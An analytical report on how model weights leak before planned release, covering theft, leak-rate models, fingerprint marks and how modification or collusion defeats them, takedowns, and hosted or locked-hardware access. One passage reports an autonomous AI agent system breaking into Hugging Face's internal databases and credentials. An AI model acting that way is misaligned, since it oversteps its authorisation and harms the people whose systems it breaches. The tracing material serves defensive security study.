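Someone who was never given the weights can steal them by breaking into the systems of the developer or any other holder. The best-documented case is NovelAI, a service that generates stories and images for paying users. It suffered a breach in early October 2022, and its private software was soon circulating online.

On 30 November the service's owner, Anlatan, asked GitHub to remove a user's project and 23 copies that others had made of it. GitHub (2022) published the request, in which Anlatan says it had caught the user a second time "distributing our model and development code". Anlatan made the request under penalty of perjury, so it is reasonably good evidence that the model got out as well as the program around it. The project's page linked to downloads of the stolen software. The project's name included "lowvram", short for low video memory, so within eight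 weeks of the breach people were offering a version for graphics cards with little memory.

NovelAI sold access to its model and meant to keep the weights private indefinitely, so the theft did not break a planned release delay. It is still relevant to delays because weights awaiting release are stored on the same kinds of servers as weights that will never be released. A delay gives thieves weeks or months to steal weights they could otherwise download.

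Public cases are also least informative about theft. The NovelAI files became known because people shared them. A government or competitor that stole a model would more likely use it privately, and the developer might never notice. Such a theft would break the secrecy of a defender-first window without any premature publication. The absence of well-documented thefts from the largest developers is therefore weak evidence that none has happened.

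The sites that distribute models are targets too. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reported that an autonomous AI agent system had broken into Hugging Face in July 2026 and reached some of its internal databases and service credentials. OpenAI has since concluded that its own agents were probably responsible. Outsiders can also copy some of a model's abilities without taking the weights, by training another model on its answers. US agencies accuse six China-based firms of doing this on a large scale, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026).

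### Government testers

A rule that delays a model's release may also require a public agency to test the model during the delay. If the agency receives the weights, it or its contractors could lose them in any of the ways that a company can. The agency would also be an attractive target because it might hold unreleased models from several developers at once.

None of the leaks described above is known to have come from a government tester. This is weak evidence that such testers are secure, because few of them have held model weights. SiliconANGLE cites reports that the National Security Agency and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation both had access to Mythos in April 2026, and that the Treasury was seeking it. The two agencies with access may not have held the weights, since an agency can use a model through the developer's servers.

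Hosted access is enough for the many tests that consist of giving a model tasks and recording the answers. Testers need the weights, or a developer willing to make changes for them, to see what the model can do after someone has removed its safeguards by fine-tuning. This test is important for an open-weight model because the public will be able to fine-tune it the same way after release. A rule that kept the weights from the testing agency would reduce the risk of a leak but could weaken the test.

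### How long it takes to copy the file

All these routes end with someone copying a file, which the size of modern models might make difficult. The file's size is the number of weights multiplied by the number of bytes each weight takes up. Developers commonly use two bytes per weight, and quantising can reduce that to one byte or half a byte.

The largest LLaMA has 65 billion weights, so at two bytes each it takes up 130 GB. A one-gigabit-per-second connection, which many offices and some homes have, carries 125 MB per second and would transfer the model in about 17 minutes. The table gives the same calculation for other models. The last row is a hypothetical model, more than 40 times as large as LLaMA, stored at half a byte per weight.

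| Model | Weights | Bytes per weight | File size | Time at 1 gigabit per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miqu, most precise version | 70 billion | about 0.6 | 45 GB | 6 minutes |
| LLaMA, largest version | 65 billion | 2 | 130 GB | 17 minutes |
| WizardLM-2 8x22B | 141 billion | 2 | 282 GB | 38 minutes |
| Llama 3.1, largest version | 405 billion | 2 | 810 GB | 1 hour 48 minutes |
| Hypothetical very large model | 2.8 trillion | 0.5 | 1.4 TB | about 3 hours |

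Reports of the Llama 3.1 leak give its size as 764 GB, while the table gives 810 GB, probably because they use different units. Many programs count a gigabyte as 1,024³ bytes, and 764 of those make about 820 billion bytes, within 2% of the table's calculated size.

The times in the table assume that the connection is the only limit, but the sender may be slower than the receiver. Shawn Presser faced a wait of more than 16 hours for the LLaMA torrent, which works out to around 4 MB per second, while Meta's server could have sent the same files in about 18 minutes. Both times are short compared with a delay of two weeks. A person inside the building doesn't need a network, since even the 1.4 TB file would fit on a portable drive costing perhaps a hundred dollars.

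Microsoft removed WizardLM-2 after a few hours, but this quick reaction failed, partly because anyone with a gigabit connection could have downloaded the whole file in under 40 minutes.

Running a model is harder than copying it, because the computer has to keep the weights in fast memory and not just on a disk. A graphics chip for data centres may have 80 GB of it. The Decoder's *OpenAI releases its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 with gpt-oss* reports that the larger gpt-oss model, with about 120 billion weights, fits on one such chip, and that OpenAI designed the smaller one for machines with 16 GB. Stable Diffusion needed only 6.9 GB, which a gaming computer could have.

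Almost no home users could run the largest version of Llama 3.1. At two bytes per weight it needs 810 GB, more than the 640 GB in a common type of server with eight 80 GB chips. At one byte per weight it needs 405 GB, which fits. Meta quantised the model to one byte for its own services so that it could run within a single server, according to the passage Willison quotes from its announcement. The hypothetical model of 2.8 trillion weights would need at least 18 such chips, or three servers, even at half a byte per weight.

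Size therefore limits how many people, especially hobbyists, can use a leaked model in the first days. The limit shrinks as people quantise the model, as LLaMA's users did within weeks. Size is much less of an obstacle to a company, a well-funded criminal group or a government, which can buy or rent the servers. One organisation with the hardware can also run the leaked model for thousands of people who could not load it themselves.

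## How long is a delay likely to last as more people hold the weights?

Copying even a very large model takes only hours, so the length of a delay depends mostly on the people who hold the file. Simple arithmetic shows how fast the risk of a leak grows with their number, but it depends on how likely a single holder is to leak, and nobody has measured that.

### A leak rate for each holder

Suppose that N holders have the weights and that each leaks at a rate of p a year. At p = 0.02, about one holder in fifty would leak in a year. A single leak ends the delay, so the holders' rates add up to a total leak rate, h = Np. If h stays constant, the chance of at least one leak by time t is

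1 − exp(−ht),

where exp is the exponential function and t is in years. For 50 holders at p = 0.02, h is 1 a year. Thirty days is 0.082 of a year, and 1 − exp(−0.082) gives a leak chance of about 8%.

A window of length T protects the model until the first leak or the planned date, whichever comes first. The average protected time is the chance that no leak has happened yet, exp(−ht), added up over every moment of the window. The sum comes to

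(1 − exp(−hT))/h.

The table uses p = 0.02 throughout. That value is invented, and it serves only to show how the formulas behave.

| Holders | Total leak rate per year | Leak within 30 days | Leak within 90 days | Average protected time, 90-day window | Average protected time, one-year window |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.1 | 0.8% | 2% | 89 days | 347 days |
| 50 | 1 | 8% | 22% | 80 days | 231 days |
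| 500 | 10 | 56% | 92% | 33 days | 36 days |

With 500 holders, extending the window from 90 days to a year adds only three protected days on average. The average cannot exceed 1/h, here 36.5 days, however long the official window is. A regulator who wanted more time would have to reduce the number of holders or make each one less likely to leak.

The risk of a leak depends on the number of holders multiplied by the time they have the weights. Giving the weights to 500 holders for 9 days is therefore as risky as giving them to 50 holders for 90 days.

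### Who a delay holds back

A delay can also fail if the people it aims to stop get the same ability elsewhere. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models this threat and compares controlled access through a host, early access for defenders followed by public release, immediate release with safeguards, and immediate release with few restrictions.

Commey's sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, can look for a substitute when a model is restricted. They might steal weights, use a foreign model, buy access through a middleman or train a copy on a hosted model's answers. Defenders, such as maintainers of small software projects, can also look for substitutes but often have fewer ways to get them. Opportunistic attackers mostly act only when a capable model is easy to obtain.

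Each group finds a substitute at a constant rate, just as each holder leaks at a constant rate in the simple model. Commey's baseline rates are 0.95 a year for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders. The average wait is one divided by the rate, or about 1.05 years for the adversaries and 1.43 years for the defenders. On these figures, restricting the model leaves defenders without the ability for an average of about four and a half months longer than the adversaries.

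Commey proves a more general version of this result. The proof measures how long each group has the ability, counting later years for less. For a group that finds substitutes at rate λ, with a yearly discount rate ρ, this discounted time is λ/(ρ(λ + ρ)), which rises as λ rises. Restriction therefore gives adversaries more discounted time than defenders exactly when adversaries find substitutes faster. At the baseline, with ρ = 0.35, the totals are 2.09 years for adversaries and 1.90 for defenders.

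This doesn't show that developers should publish immediately. Opportunistic attackers have few substitutes, so a public release gives them nearly the whole benefit of the model, and nobody can recall the copies. Commey's full comparison penalizes both problems. In the baseline case, a defender-first window of 1.72 years scores best, at −1.067 against −1.112 for immediate release with safeguards. The scores have no natural unit, and Commey warns against treating the window's length as a recommendation, because the calculation allowed no window longer than two years.

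The ranking also changes with the inputs. Across 2,048 combinations, immediate release with safeguards ranked first in 43.6%, the defender-first window in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3%, and release with few restrictions in the rest. Commey chose the input ranges, so these shares are not probabilities.

There is little evidence on actual substitution rates. Commey cites a July 2026 finding by the UK AI Security Institute that leading open-weight models performed about as well on cybersecurity tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. That might suggest adversaries wait less than the 1.05 years in the baseline. Commey does not convert the gap into a rate, because the time between two releases differs from the time a particular attacker needs to obtain a model and use it.

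### Adding leaks to a defender-first window

In Commey's model, a defender-first window succeeds if the chosen defenders finish deploying their protection before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders deploy at rate μ, adversaries find substitutes at rate λ and the window lasts T years, the chance of success is

μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − exp(−(μ + λ)T)).

The first part is the chance that defenders would win a race with no time limit. The second is the chance that somebody finishes within the window. Commey's baseline for μ is 2.5 a year, so defenders need about 146 days on average.

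Commey notes that the model omits leaks by the selected recipients. These leaks are easy to add because the model already sums the rates of an adversary's separate routes to a substitute. The results below, which are not Commey's, come from replacing λ with λ + h in the formula, with h calculated at an invented rate of 0.02 per holder.

| Recipients who hold the weights | 30-day window succeeds | 90-day window succeeds | One-year window succeeds |
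|---|---|---|---|
| Leaks ignored | 18% | 42% | 70% |
| 50 | 17% | 37% | 56% |
| 500 | 12% | 18% | 19% |

Leaks do the most harm in long windows. In a 30-day window, the bigger problem is that few defenders finish in time. Even if nobody leaked and adversaries never found a substitute, defenders who need 146 days on average would finish within 30 days only about 19% of the time. Adding 500 holders who might leak and an active adversary lowers that to 12%.

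In a short window, leaks matter more when defenders work faster. If defenders needed 15 days on average, a 30-day window would succeed 84% of the time without leaks, 82% with 50 holders and 65% with 500. Keeping the weights secret for a short time therefore protects very little unless patches are nearly ready.

With 500 holders and Commey's slower defenders, no window succeeds more than 19% of the time. The 1.72-year window that scored best at the baseline would leak 82% of the time with 50 holders. Its lead over immediate release was small and might disappear at that leak rate.

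The extension probably overestimates the damage. Commey's adversary rate already covers theft and leakage in general, so adding h may count some leaks twice. The calculation also assumes that a leaked copy reaches adversaries immediately and that they have the hardware to run it. A recipient who leaks the file to one friend may not have helped any attacker.

In the original model, Commey treats a wider group of recipients as a benefit, because more defenders cover more software, but leaves out the added risk of a leak. If each recipient gets the weights, a company that protects very little adds as much to the leak rate, h, as one that protects millions of people. Defenders who use a hosted copy add nothing to h.

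### How far to trust the model

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, used a similar model to estimate how long a conspiracy could stay secret. He assumed that each person who knows the secret has the same small chance each year of exposing it, on purpose or by accident. He estimated that chance from three exposed scandals: the US National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance programme, the Tuskegee syphilis study and the FBI's misuse of forensic evidence.

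The PRISM case gave a leak probability of about 4 in a million per person per year, based on 30,000 staff and six years. The Tuskegee study gave almost the same figure, and the FBI scandal gave 245 in a million, based on 500 staff and six years. Grimes deliberately used total staff numbers, which makes these estimates low. A commenter on PLOS ONE's website objected that the whole calculation rested on a probability taken from three examples, one of which gave a figure more than 50 times the other two.

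Even the highest of Grimes's estimates is about 80 times lower than 0.02, but it describes people hiding a scandal, who may be punished for their part in it if it comes out. An enthusiast with a new model may instead win admiration by sharing it. Grimes expects the leak rate to vary with how invested people are in the secret. His figures can't be used as the leak rate for weights, but they suggest that it could vary enormously between groups. A sixtyfold error in p matters as much as a sixtyfold error in the number of holders.

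His formula for the total rate, 1 − (1 − p)^N, also fails for large releases. It can't exceed 1 a year, so it gives at most a 2% chance of a leak within seven days, even if a million people have the file. LLaMA leaked in about a week. The simpler formula, Np, has no upper limit, and the two nearly agree when Np is small.

The assumption that the leak rate stays constant is also doubtful. LLaMA leaked soon after researchers received it, and Llama 3.1 leaked the day before its launch, when partners were preparing to offer it. If holders are most tempted when they first get a file, short windows are riskier than the first table suggests. Grimes's *Correction* (2016) gives a general formula for changing rates, which replaces ht with the total of the rate over the whole period.

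The general formula also covers staged access, where the number of holders grows. Suppose 50 holders have the weights for 60 days and 500 have them for the next 30. The chance of a leak over the 90 days is 63%, compared with 92% if all 500 had the weights from the start. If the larger group has them only for the last three days, the chance falls to 27%.

The model also assumes that holders leak independently. Fifty companies that store their copies with one cloud provider share a risk, since a single break-in could expose every copy. If that were the only danger, the fifty together would be no more likely to leak than one company alone, and the formula would overstate the chance of a leak. The formula also overstates that chance if we are unsure of p. If p is equally likely to be 0.002 or 0.038, its average is still 0.02, but the chance of a leak from a group of 500 holders within 30 days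 falls from 56% to 43%.

The least realistic assumption is that all holders are equally careful. When holders differ, h is the sum of their separate leak rates, and one careless holder can account for most of it. If 49 holders each leak at a rate of 0.002 a year and one leaks at 0.5, the careless one accounts for 84% of the total, and removing ten of the careful ones would lower it by only 3%. A company also counts as one holder, however many of its employees can open the file.

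### Delays that lasted and delays that did not

As far as anyone knows, some developers have kept weights private until the planned date. The most recent is Mistral, whose miqu model was leaked by a customer's employee. According to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*, Mistral offered a hosted preview of the model on 6 October 2026 and promised to publish the weights by the end of the month. It published them on 29 October, the same day the model was announced on Hugging Face's blog (merve, 2026, *Welcome Le Chonk*).

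Mistral kept training the model during those 23 days. Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, reports that the extra training raised the model's scores for coding and cyber defence. Mistral reports that its score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding test, rose from 28% to 41%. A thief who copied the weights in the first week would have got a weaker model than the one the public received. Mistral thanked early-access customers and worked with cybersecurity vendors during the preview, but it did not say whether any of them had the weights.

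Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, did something similar with Kimi K3. According to Commey, it released the hosted model on 16 July 2026 and the weights on 27 July. The table compares these two cases with GPT-2, GLM-5.3 and the known leaks.

| Model | Arrangement before publication | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, full version (2019) | Staged release, larger versions shared with partners | Published after 264 days, no known leak |
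| Kimi K3 (2026) | Hosted access first | Published after 11 days, no known leak |
| GLM-5.3 (2026) | Two-week hold for safety testing | Published after 14 days, no known leak |
| Mistral Large 4 (2026) | Hosted preview | Published after 23 days, no known leak |
| Stable Diffusion (2022) | Hosted test, weights sent to approved researchers | Leaked about five days early |
| LLaMA (2023) | Weights sent to approved researchers, no public date | Leaked after about a week |
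| miqu-1-70b (2024) | Weights sent to selected customers, no public date | Leaked within about four months of the main training |
| Llama 3.1 (2024) | Preparation for a fixed launch date | Leaked about a day early |

WizardLM-2 is missing because Microsoft's own researchers published it by mistake, and NovelAI because its owner never planned to release the weights.

In three of the four leaks, the developer had sent the weights to outsiders. The three delays from 2026 without a known leak relied mainly on hosting the model or holding it back. This fits the idea that the number of holders matters, but the cases also differ in the length of the wait, the appeal of the model and the kind of people involved. No developer in the table has published a full count of the people who held its weights.

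The four clean delays last 312 days in total. If each model had 50 holders and p = 0.02, the chance that none of the four leaked during its delay would be 43%. With 500 holders each, it would be about 1 in 5,000. So either p is well below 0.02 or these models had far fewer than 500 holders. The second seems likely because GPT-2 accounts for 264 of the 312 days, and OpenAI shared it with only a few partners, at a time when far fewer people wanted such models.

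LLaMA leaked after seven days, which gives a rough estimate of 52 leaks a year in total. Divided among the 4,000 researchers mentioned by The New York Times, that is 0.013 per researcher per year. This is close to the invented 0.02, but the agreement means little, because a single leak after seven days is consistent with total rates from about 1 to 190 a year. Meta may also have approved only some of the 4,000 by then. If it had approved 400, the same calculation would give 0.13.

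### Why the known cases are a biased sample

LLaMA is in the calculation only because it leaked. Grimes acknowledged the same problem with his scandals, conceding that per-person leak rates estimated from exposed conspiracies might be too high. He thought he had more than offset this by counting every employee as a conspirator. Nobody has a similar correction for model weights, because we don't know how many people held the models that stayed private.

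Leaks attract more attention than successful delays because reporters write about them and enthusiasts share the files. A successful delay ends with an ordinary product announcement, and many delays are never announced. A developer that finishes a model in March and publishes it in May may have given copies to a dozen chip and cloud companies in between, but the public sees only the release date. Commey lists Llama 3.1, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss as models whose weights appeared on the day of their announcement, but that date doesn't show how long partners had already held them.

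The table leaves out the delays that succeeded, which makes a large difference to the failure rate. Its four leaks would be a 40% failure rate if developers had attempted ten such delays, and 1% if they had attempted 400. Both totals are hypothetical, and nobody has counted the real one.

Some leaks are missing too, because private sharing and theft by governments rarely become public. "No known leak" in the table means only that nobody has reported one. We can't tell whether unreported leaks lower the apparent leak rate more than unrecorded successes raise it.

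Better records would help in estimating p. Commey proposes noting when a developer announces each model, when it offers hosted access, when it publishes the weights and when particular users can run them, and calls for records of who receives a model before release. The estimate would require the number of holders and how many days each one had the file, for successful delays as well as leaks. The records would also have to cover many releases. Being 95% confident that p is below 0.02 would take about 150 holder-years without a leak, where one holder-year is one holder keeping the file for a year. Fifty holders over a 30-day window supply about four holder-years, so it would take 37 such windows in a row without a leak.

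## Can leaked weights be traced or withdrawn?

Holders are presumably less likely to leak a model if they think the developer would trace the leak to them. Developers can hide marks in a model to identify who held a leaked copy, but researchers have tested these marks mostly in the laboratory. Developers can also ask websites to remove a leaked file. Meta did this after a leak, with little effect.

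### How a mark identifies a copy

If every copy of a model carries the same hidden mark, the mark can identify only the company that made the model. To find out whose copy leaked, the developer needs a fingerprint, a mark that differs from one holder to the next. Many researchers call both kinds of mark fingerprints, and most published tests concern marks that identify the developer. Mistral's chief executive called the miqu file watermarked without saying which kind of mark it had.

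A developer can put an identifying mark in the weights themselves. It chooses a secret pattern of very small increases and decreases across thousands of weights. Adding the pattern to the weights stores a 1, and subtracting it stores a 0. A few dozen patterns can hold a serial number. To read the number, the developer needs the leaked file. It subtracts the original weights from the leaked ones and checks whether each pattern was added or subtracted.

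A developer can also put a mark in the model's behaviour by training it to give an odd reply to a secret prompt. The developer can then test a suspicious copy by typing the prompt, even if someone is running that copy on a server and never shares the file. *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025) describes an earlier method of this kind, in which the developer fine-tunes the model on random strings of word fragments. Each test reveals a secret prompt to the suspect, so *BlackCATT* (2026), a study of tracing among organisations that train a model together, counts how many prompts the tracer must reveal before it can accuse anyone.

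Developers can mark each holder's copy without training a new model for each one. *Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) describes a method for models made up of many sub-networks, called experts, and a router that sends each word to a few of them. The developer keeps a bank of small add-ons, each standing for one symbol at one position in a code, and merges a different combination into each licensee's copy. The combination affects which experts the router picks for certain secret prompts, and the tracer reads the code from those choices. With six positions and four possible symbols at each, for example, 24 add-ons would give 4,096 different codes, enough for the 4,000 researchers who reportedly received LLaMA.

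In practice the code needs to be longer, because people alter the copy and damage part of the mark. Suppose each of 4,000 holders has a random code of 64 zeros and ones, and eight digits of the code in the leaked copy have changed. The tracer looks for a holder whose code matches it in at least 56 places. An unrelated code has about a one in 3.6 billion chance of matching that well, so the chance of a false match with any of the 3,999 innocent holders is about one in 900,000. This calculation assumes that the damage is random and that the leaker acted alone.

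### How well marks survive changes to the model

Leaked models rarely stay unchanged. LLaMA's users quantised it within weeks, and miqu appeared only in quantised form. *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the field, lists four kinds of change that a mark should withstand: fine-tuning, quantising, pruning (removing weights that matter little) and merging the model with another one. According to the survey, fine-tuning was the main test in the past.

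Several older marks fail that test. *EverTracer* (2025) compares marking methods by fine-tuning marked models on three public sets of instructions, with about 6,000, 15,000 and 52,000 examples, and measuring the share of secret prompts that still get the expected reply. The share fell to nearly 0% for a method called HashChain. A second method lasted better overall but also dropped to 0% on some versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3. The person doing the fine-tuning did not need to know that the mark existed. *EverTracer* proposes a different kind of mark, based on text the model has memorised, and reports that it is more reliable than marks that rely on odd replies.

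Newer marks do better in their inventors' tests. *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026), which generates the marked weights from a text description, reports that its mark still worked after quantisation and that most models kept it after fine-tuning on general instructions or medical conversations. *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (2025) reports that its mark survived both quantisation methods tested, while a rival's did not, although each needed about 1,000 questions to detect.

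*CTCC* (2025) tests merging by blending a marked model with another in varying proportions, and reports better results than for competing marks. It also reports that one competitor, ProFlingo, withstood merging and fine-tuning fairly well but pruning badly. A developer can't assume that a mark that withstands one change will withstand the others, and it has to choose the mark before it knows how people will modify the model.

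The clearest figures on telling holders apart come from outside language models. *ZK-Trace* (2026) studies stations that monitor interference with satellite navigation and share one model. Each station's copy is marked individually when it is sent out, and the tracer can read the mark without the station's cooperation. The tracer identified the right station in all 100 trials on each dataset with ten holders, and in all 400 trials with 40 holders. It never identified an innocent station as the source. If the trials were independent, the 400 successes put the failure rate below about 0.75%, with 95% confidence.

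The mark lowered the copy's accuracy by about 4.5 percentage points. That would be a serious drawback in a delayed release, because a security partner would be testing a slightly worse model than the public would later get. The loss may be smaller for large language models, which have far more weights in which to spread a mark, but *ZK-Trace* does not show whether it is. Forty holders is also far fewer than Meta's 4,000.

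Tracing gets harder when several holders combine their copies to blur the marks. Two random 64-bit codes agree in about 32 places, but four agree in only about eight, so combining more copies leaves less evidence for tracing. *ZK-Trace* traced every pair of holders it tested. Designing the marks to withstand three holders increased the accuracy loss to 4.8 points on the satellite data and 6.1 on a standard set of small images. *Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* warns that with more licensees, different groups are more likely to leave indistinguishable patterns, and it proposes a larger bank of add-ons to address this.

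*Efficient, Robust, and Anti-Collusion Fingerprinting of Image Diffusion Models* (2026) raises the more basic objection that tracing can identify such a group only after it has made the combined copy. It proposes marking copies of an image generator so that combining them produces a useless model. This might stop holders from working together, but it would not stop one of them from publishing an unaltered copy. Nothing public suggests that the people who leaked LLaMA or miqu did anything more elaborate than that.

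### From the holder to the person

A fingerprint shows which company or laboratory was sent the copy that leaked. It doesn't identify the person who leaked it, or show that the person worked there, since a copy stolen by an outsider would carry the same fingerprint.

Finding whoever leaked the weights takes ordinary evidence. The holder would need logs, kept from the day the file arrived, showing who opened or copied it and when. The site where the file appeared might have the uploader's account name or network address, though an anonymous message board may have little information. The developer could also narrow the search by sending each person a separately marked copy. Even then, somebody else might have used that person's computer or password.

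A leak could also come from the developer, which can recreate any holder's marked copy. Under a rule that punished premature publication, a developer that wanted its model out early could publish a copy marked as a customer's. An investigator would therefore have to check who at the developer could produce or open that file.

Meta seems not to have fingerprinted LLaMA's weights. An engineer with an official copy found that it exactly matched the leaked files, which would not have happened if Meta had marked each recipient's copy differently. The download link left in the torrent was a much cruder clue, which a more careful leaker would have deleted.

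*BlackCATT* also notes that a dishonest participant may take a version from earlier in training, when the mark is weaker. A developer that sends partners early versions to help them prepare for launch would have to mark each of those as well. Tracing is also possible only if somebody finds the leaked copy.

### What takedown notices reach

Under the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a website that promptly removes material after a valid copyright notice is generally not liable for what its users uploaded. GitHub's *DMCA Takedown Policy* lets users change the disputed material before GitHub takes it down, unless the copyright owner claims the whole project. If a user makes changes and the owner then says nothing for more than two weeks, GitHub treats the notice as withdrawn.

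Users can also contest a takedown notice by filing a counter notice. Under GitHub's *Guide to Submitting a DMCA Counter Notice*, the company restores the material 10 to 14 days later unless the copyright owner has gone to court.

In a takedown notice to GitHub dated 20 March 2023, Meta objected to Shawn Presser's program for downloading LLaMA. To identify its property, Meta gave only the address of the web page announcing the model. The notice accused the site of "hosting and/or facilitating the downloading and/or streaming" of the material, wording that seems to come from notices about films and music. GitHub disabled the project and its copies.

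GitHub restored Presser's project. Plagiarism Today's *3 Count*, summarising a Business Insider article, reports that the user had filed a counter notice arguing that copyright didn't protect the material. Whether copyright protects model weights remains contested. Meta appeared to have taken no further legal action, and it is unclear whether GitHub also restored the copies.

Sites can do more than respond to takedown notices. Vice reported in March 2023 that Clement Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, had cautioned users against uploading LLaMA's weights. When a large site refuses a file, the file becomes harder to find, particularly for people whose tools download models from that site automatically.

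None of this reached the torrent, which needs no central server, and many of the people sharing it may live in countries where a US notice has little force. Private copies are even harder to reach because the developer doesn't know who has them.

There was also plenty of time to make copies. Meta sent the GitHub notice 17 days after the 4chan post, and in that time one gigabit connection running continuously could have sent out about 780 complete sets of the four LLaMA models. In June, 11 weeks after the notice, two senators questioning Meta still referred to the model's "unrestrained availability" (Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law, 2023). They did not measure how easy it was to find, but nobody seems to have thought that Meta had regained control of it.

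Tse and colleagues call open-weight release "one-directional" because a developer can release a closed model's weights later but can't withdraw them afterward. A corrected version helps only those who choose to install it. The same limits apply to a leak, which may also happen before the developer has finished its safeguards.

If nobody can recall the weights, the remaining defence is to make misuse less damaging. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) lists measures against AI-assisted cyberattacks, including regularly searching for weak points, dividing networks into separate parts and keeping backups offline. It also warns that there is little concrete evidence on how well such measures work against AI. They help whether the weights are released on schedule or leak three months early, but a leak leaves less time to put them in place.

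### The hosted model that its developer switched off

An operator can do much more to control a model when it has kept the weights, as Claude Fable 5 illustrates. Anthropic released this hosted model on 9 June 2026, together with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for selected security partners. Three days later, the US government ordered the company to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic understood the concern to be a technique for bypassing Fable 5's safeguards.

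Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. *Grounded*, a newsletter by aicentral, reports that requests were failing by 9:59 p.m. It gets the weekdays wrong, but the timing is plausible. *Anthropic blocks all customers' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Moon, 2026), published seven hours after the order, reported that the company had suspended all access.

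The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). By then Anthropic had added a new filter. Anthropic's own *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) states that the filter blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also refuses more harmless requests. Every user got the filter at once, whereas a developer that had published the weights could only have offered an update.

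Switching off a hosted model does not take back answers that people have already saved, or abilities that a competitor has copied by training a model on those answers. It also doesn't remove similar abilities from other models. Anthropic tested several less capable models, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7, and found that they could identify the same software flaws. If Fable 5 had about as many users as Anthropic's other models, the government's order cut off millions of people's legitimate work along with any misuse.

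The same order would have achieved far less if Anthropic had published the weights on 9 June. The company could have deleted its own download page within hours, but three days would have been plenty of time for other people to copy the file.

### What this leaves for a delay rule

Fingerprints can lengthen a delay only by changing what holders do before a leak. At the invented leak rate of 0.02 per holder, 500 holders averaged 33 protected days in a 90-day window. If the fear of being traced halved each holder's rate, the average would rise to 52 days. Nobody has measured this effect for model weights, so the halving is invented too. *BlackCATT* gives one reason to expect some deterrence, which is that holders who combine their copies cannot reliably estimate their chance of being detected.

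Fingerprints should most deter companies and named researchers who want access to the next model. They may also make these recipients more careful, since a fingerprint would point to their organisation even if the leak was an accident. They would do little to deter a thief who expects the victim to be blamed, or an employee who has seen that the known leakers suffered no public consequences. A rule that relied on fingerprints would need penalties, or at least a credible threat of losing access.

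Takedown notices help most when the delay is short. GitHub keeps a contested project offline for at least 10 to 14 days after a counter notice, and GLM-5.3's delay lasted two weeks, so a prompt notice could keep a leaked file off GitHub until the official release. People who are only curious about the model might well wait, but attackers could still download the file by torrent, and security teams would lose their intended head start.

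## What could keep weights from getting out before the release date?

A developer can reduce the risk of a leak by limiting who gets the weights and what they can do with them. Giving outsiders no file removes the most risk, while logs and staff checks remove the least because they apply to people who already have access. Fingerprints and takedown notices matter only after somebody has leaked a copy.

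### Keeping every copy with the developer

A developer can prevent leaks by outside researchers and customers by not giving them the weights. That would have prevented the LLaMA leak and, if Mistral's chief executive is right that a customer's employee was responsible, the miqu leak. It would not stop a thief who breaks into the developer's servers, or a mistake like Microsoft's early release of WizardLM-2.

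This measure also limits research the most, because only the developer can test the model and outsiders have to rely on its claims until release day. The 2026 delays that ended without a leak are only weak evidence that the measure works, because the longest lasted 23 days.

Hosted access lets testers do much of the research that withholding the weights would prevent, without giving them a file to leak. OpenAI told VentureBeat in 2023 that it offered its most capable models to outsiders through an API so that the weights "remain controlled" (*Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*).

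Testers who use an ordinary account, however, can underestimate what the public will get. Developers often screen a hosted model's answers with separate programs called classifiers, which people who download an open-weight model don't have to run. Anthropic lets some users work with models whose output these classifiers do not restrict, after its staff have checked each organisation's legitimacy, compliance with company policy and information security. A developer of open-weight models could do the same for its testers.

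Hosted access usually rules out fine-tuning tests, but the developer can fine-tune the model on its own servers with the testers' examples and return only the altered model's answers. The developer then sees what the testers are trying, however, and could train the model to pass those particular tests.

The best evidence on hosted access is the unauthorised use of Claude Mythos Preview, in which outsiders reached the model but apparently did not obtain its weights.

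### Locked hardware at the partner's site

Some partners, such as banks, can't send their data to a developer's servers, and a security firm may not want anyone to see which flaws it is investigating. The developer can instead send encrypted weights to a machine that the partner houses but can't open. The developer releases the decryption key only after the machine's processor proves, using a signing key that its manufacturer built in, that it is running the approved software. The processor then decrypts the weights only inside a protected part of its memory. Engineers call this confidential computing.

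The partner's staff can then use the model without having a readable copy, which would close the route that Mistral blamed for the miqu leak. The partner also gains some privacy, because the developer doesn't need to see its prompts. Research is restricted in the same way as with hosted access, because testers can do only what the approved software allows.

The American research organisation RAND made the general case for such barriers in its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*. It noted that most uses of the weights do not require unrestricted access to the whole file, so a developer can put the weights behind an interface that resists copying.

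The protection depends on the security of the processor and the approved software. Researchers with physical access to the machine have broken several designs of this kind, and a partner's staff would have the same access. An enthusiast with a grudge or a wish to show off would probably fail to break it, but a state agency might succeed. Nobody has reported using locked hardware in any of the delays described so far, so there is no record to judge it by.

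### Fewer, smaller and later copies

When a partner needs a readable copy of the weights, the developer can still reduce the chance of a leak by sharing them with fewer partners or for fewer days. The chance falls roughly in proportion to each. The developer then loses the findings of the partners it leaves out, and the rest have less time to work.

The developer can also send testers a lower-quality copy of the model. The miqu leak harmed Mistral less than it might have because the file was quantised, though enthusiasts still valued the copy. Testers would learn little about the real model from a copy too poor to be worth leaking.

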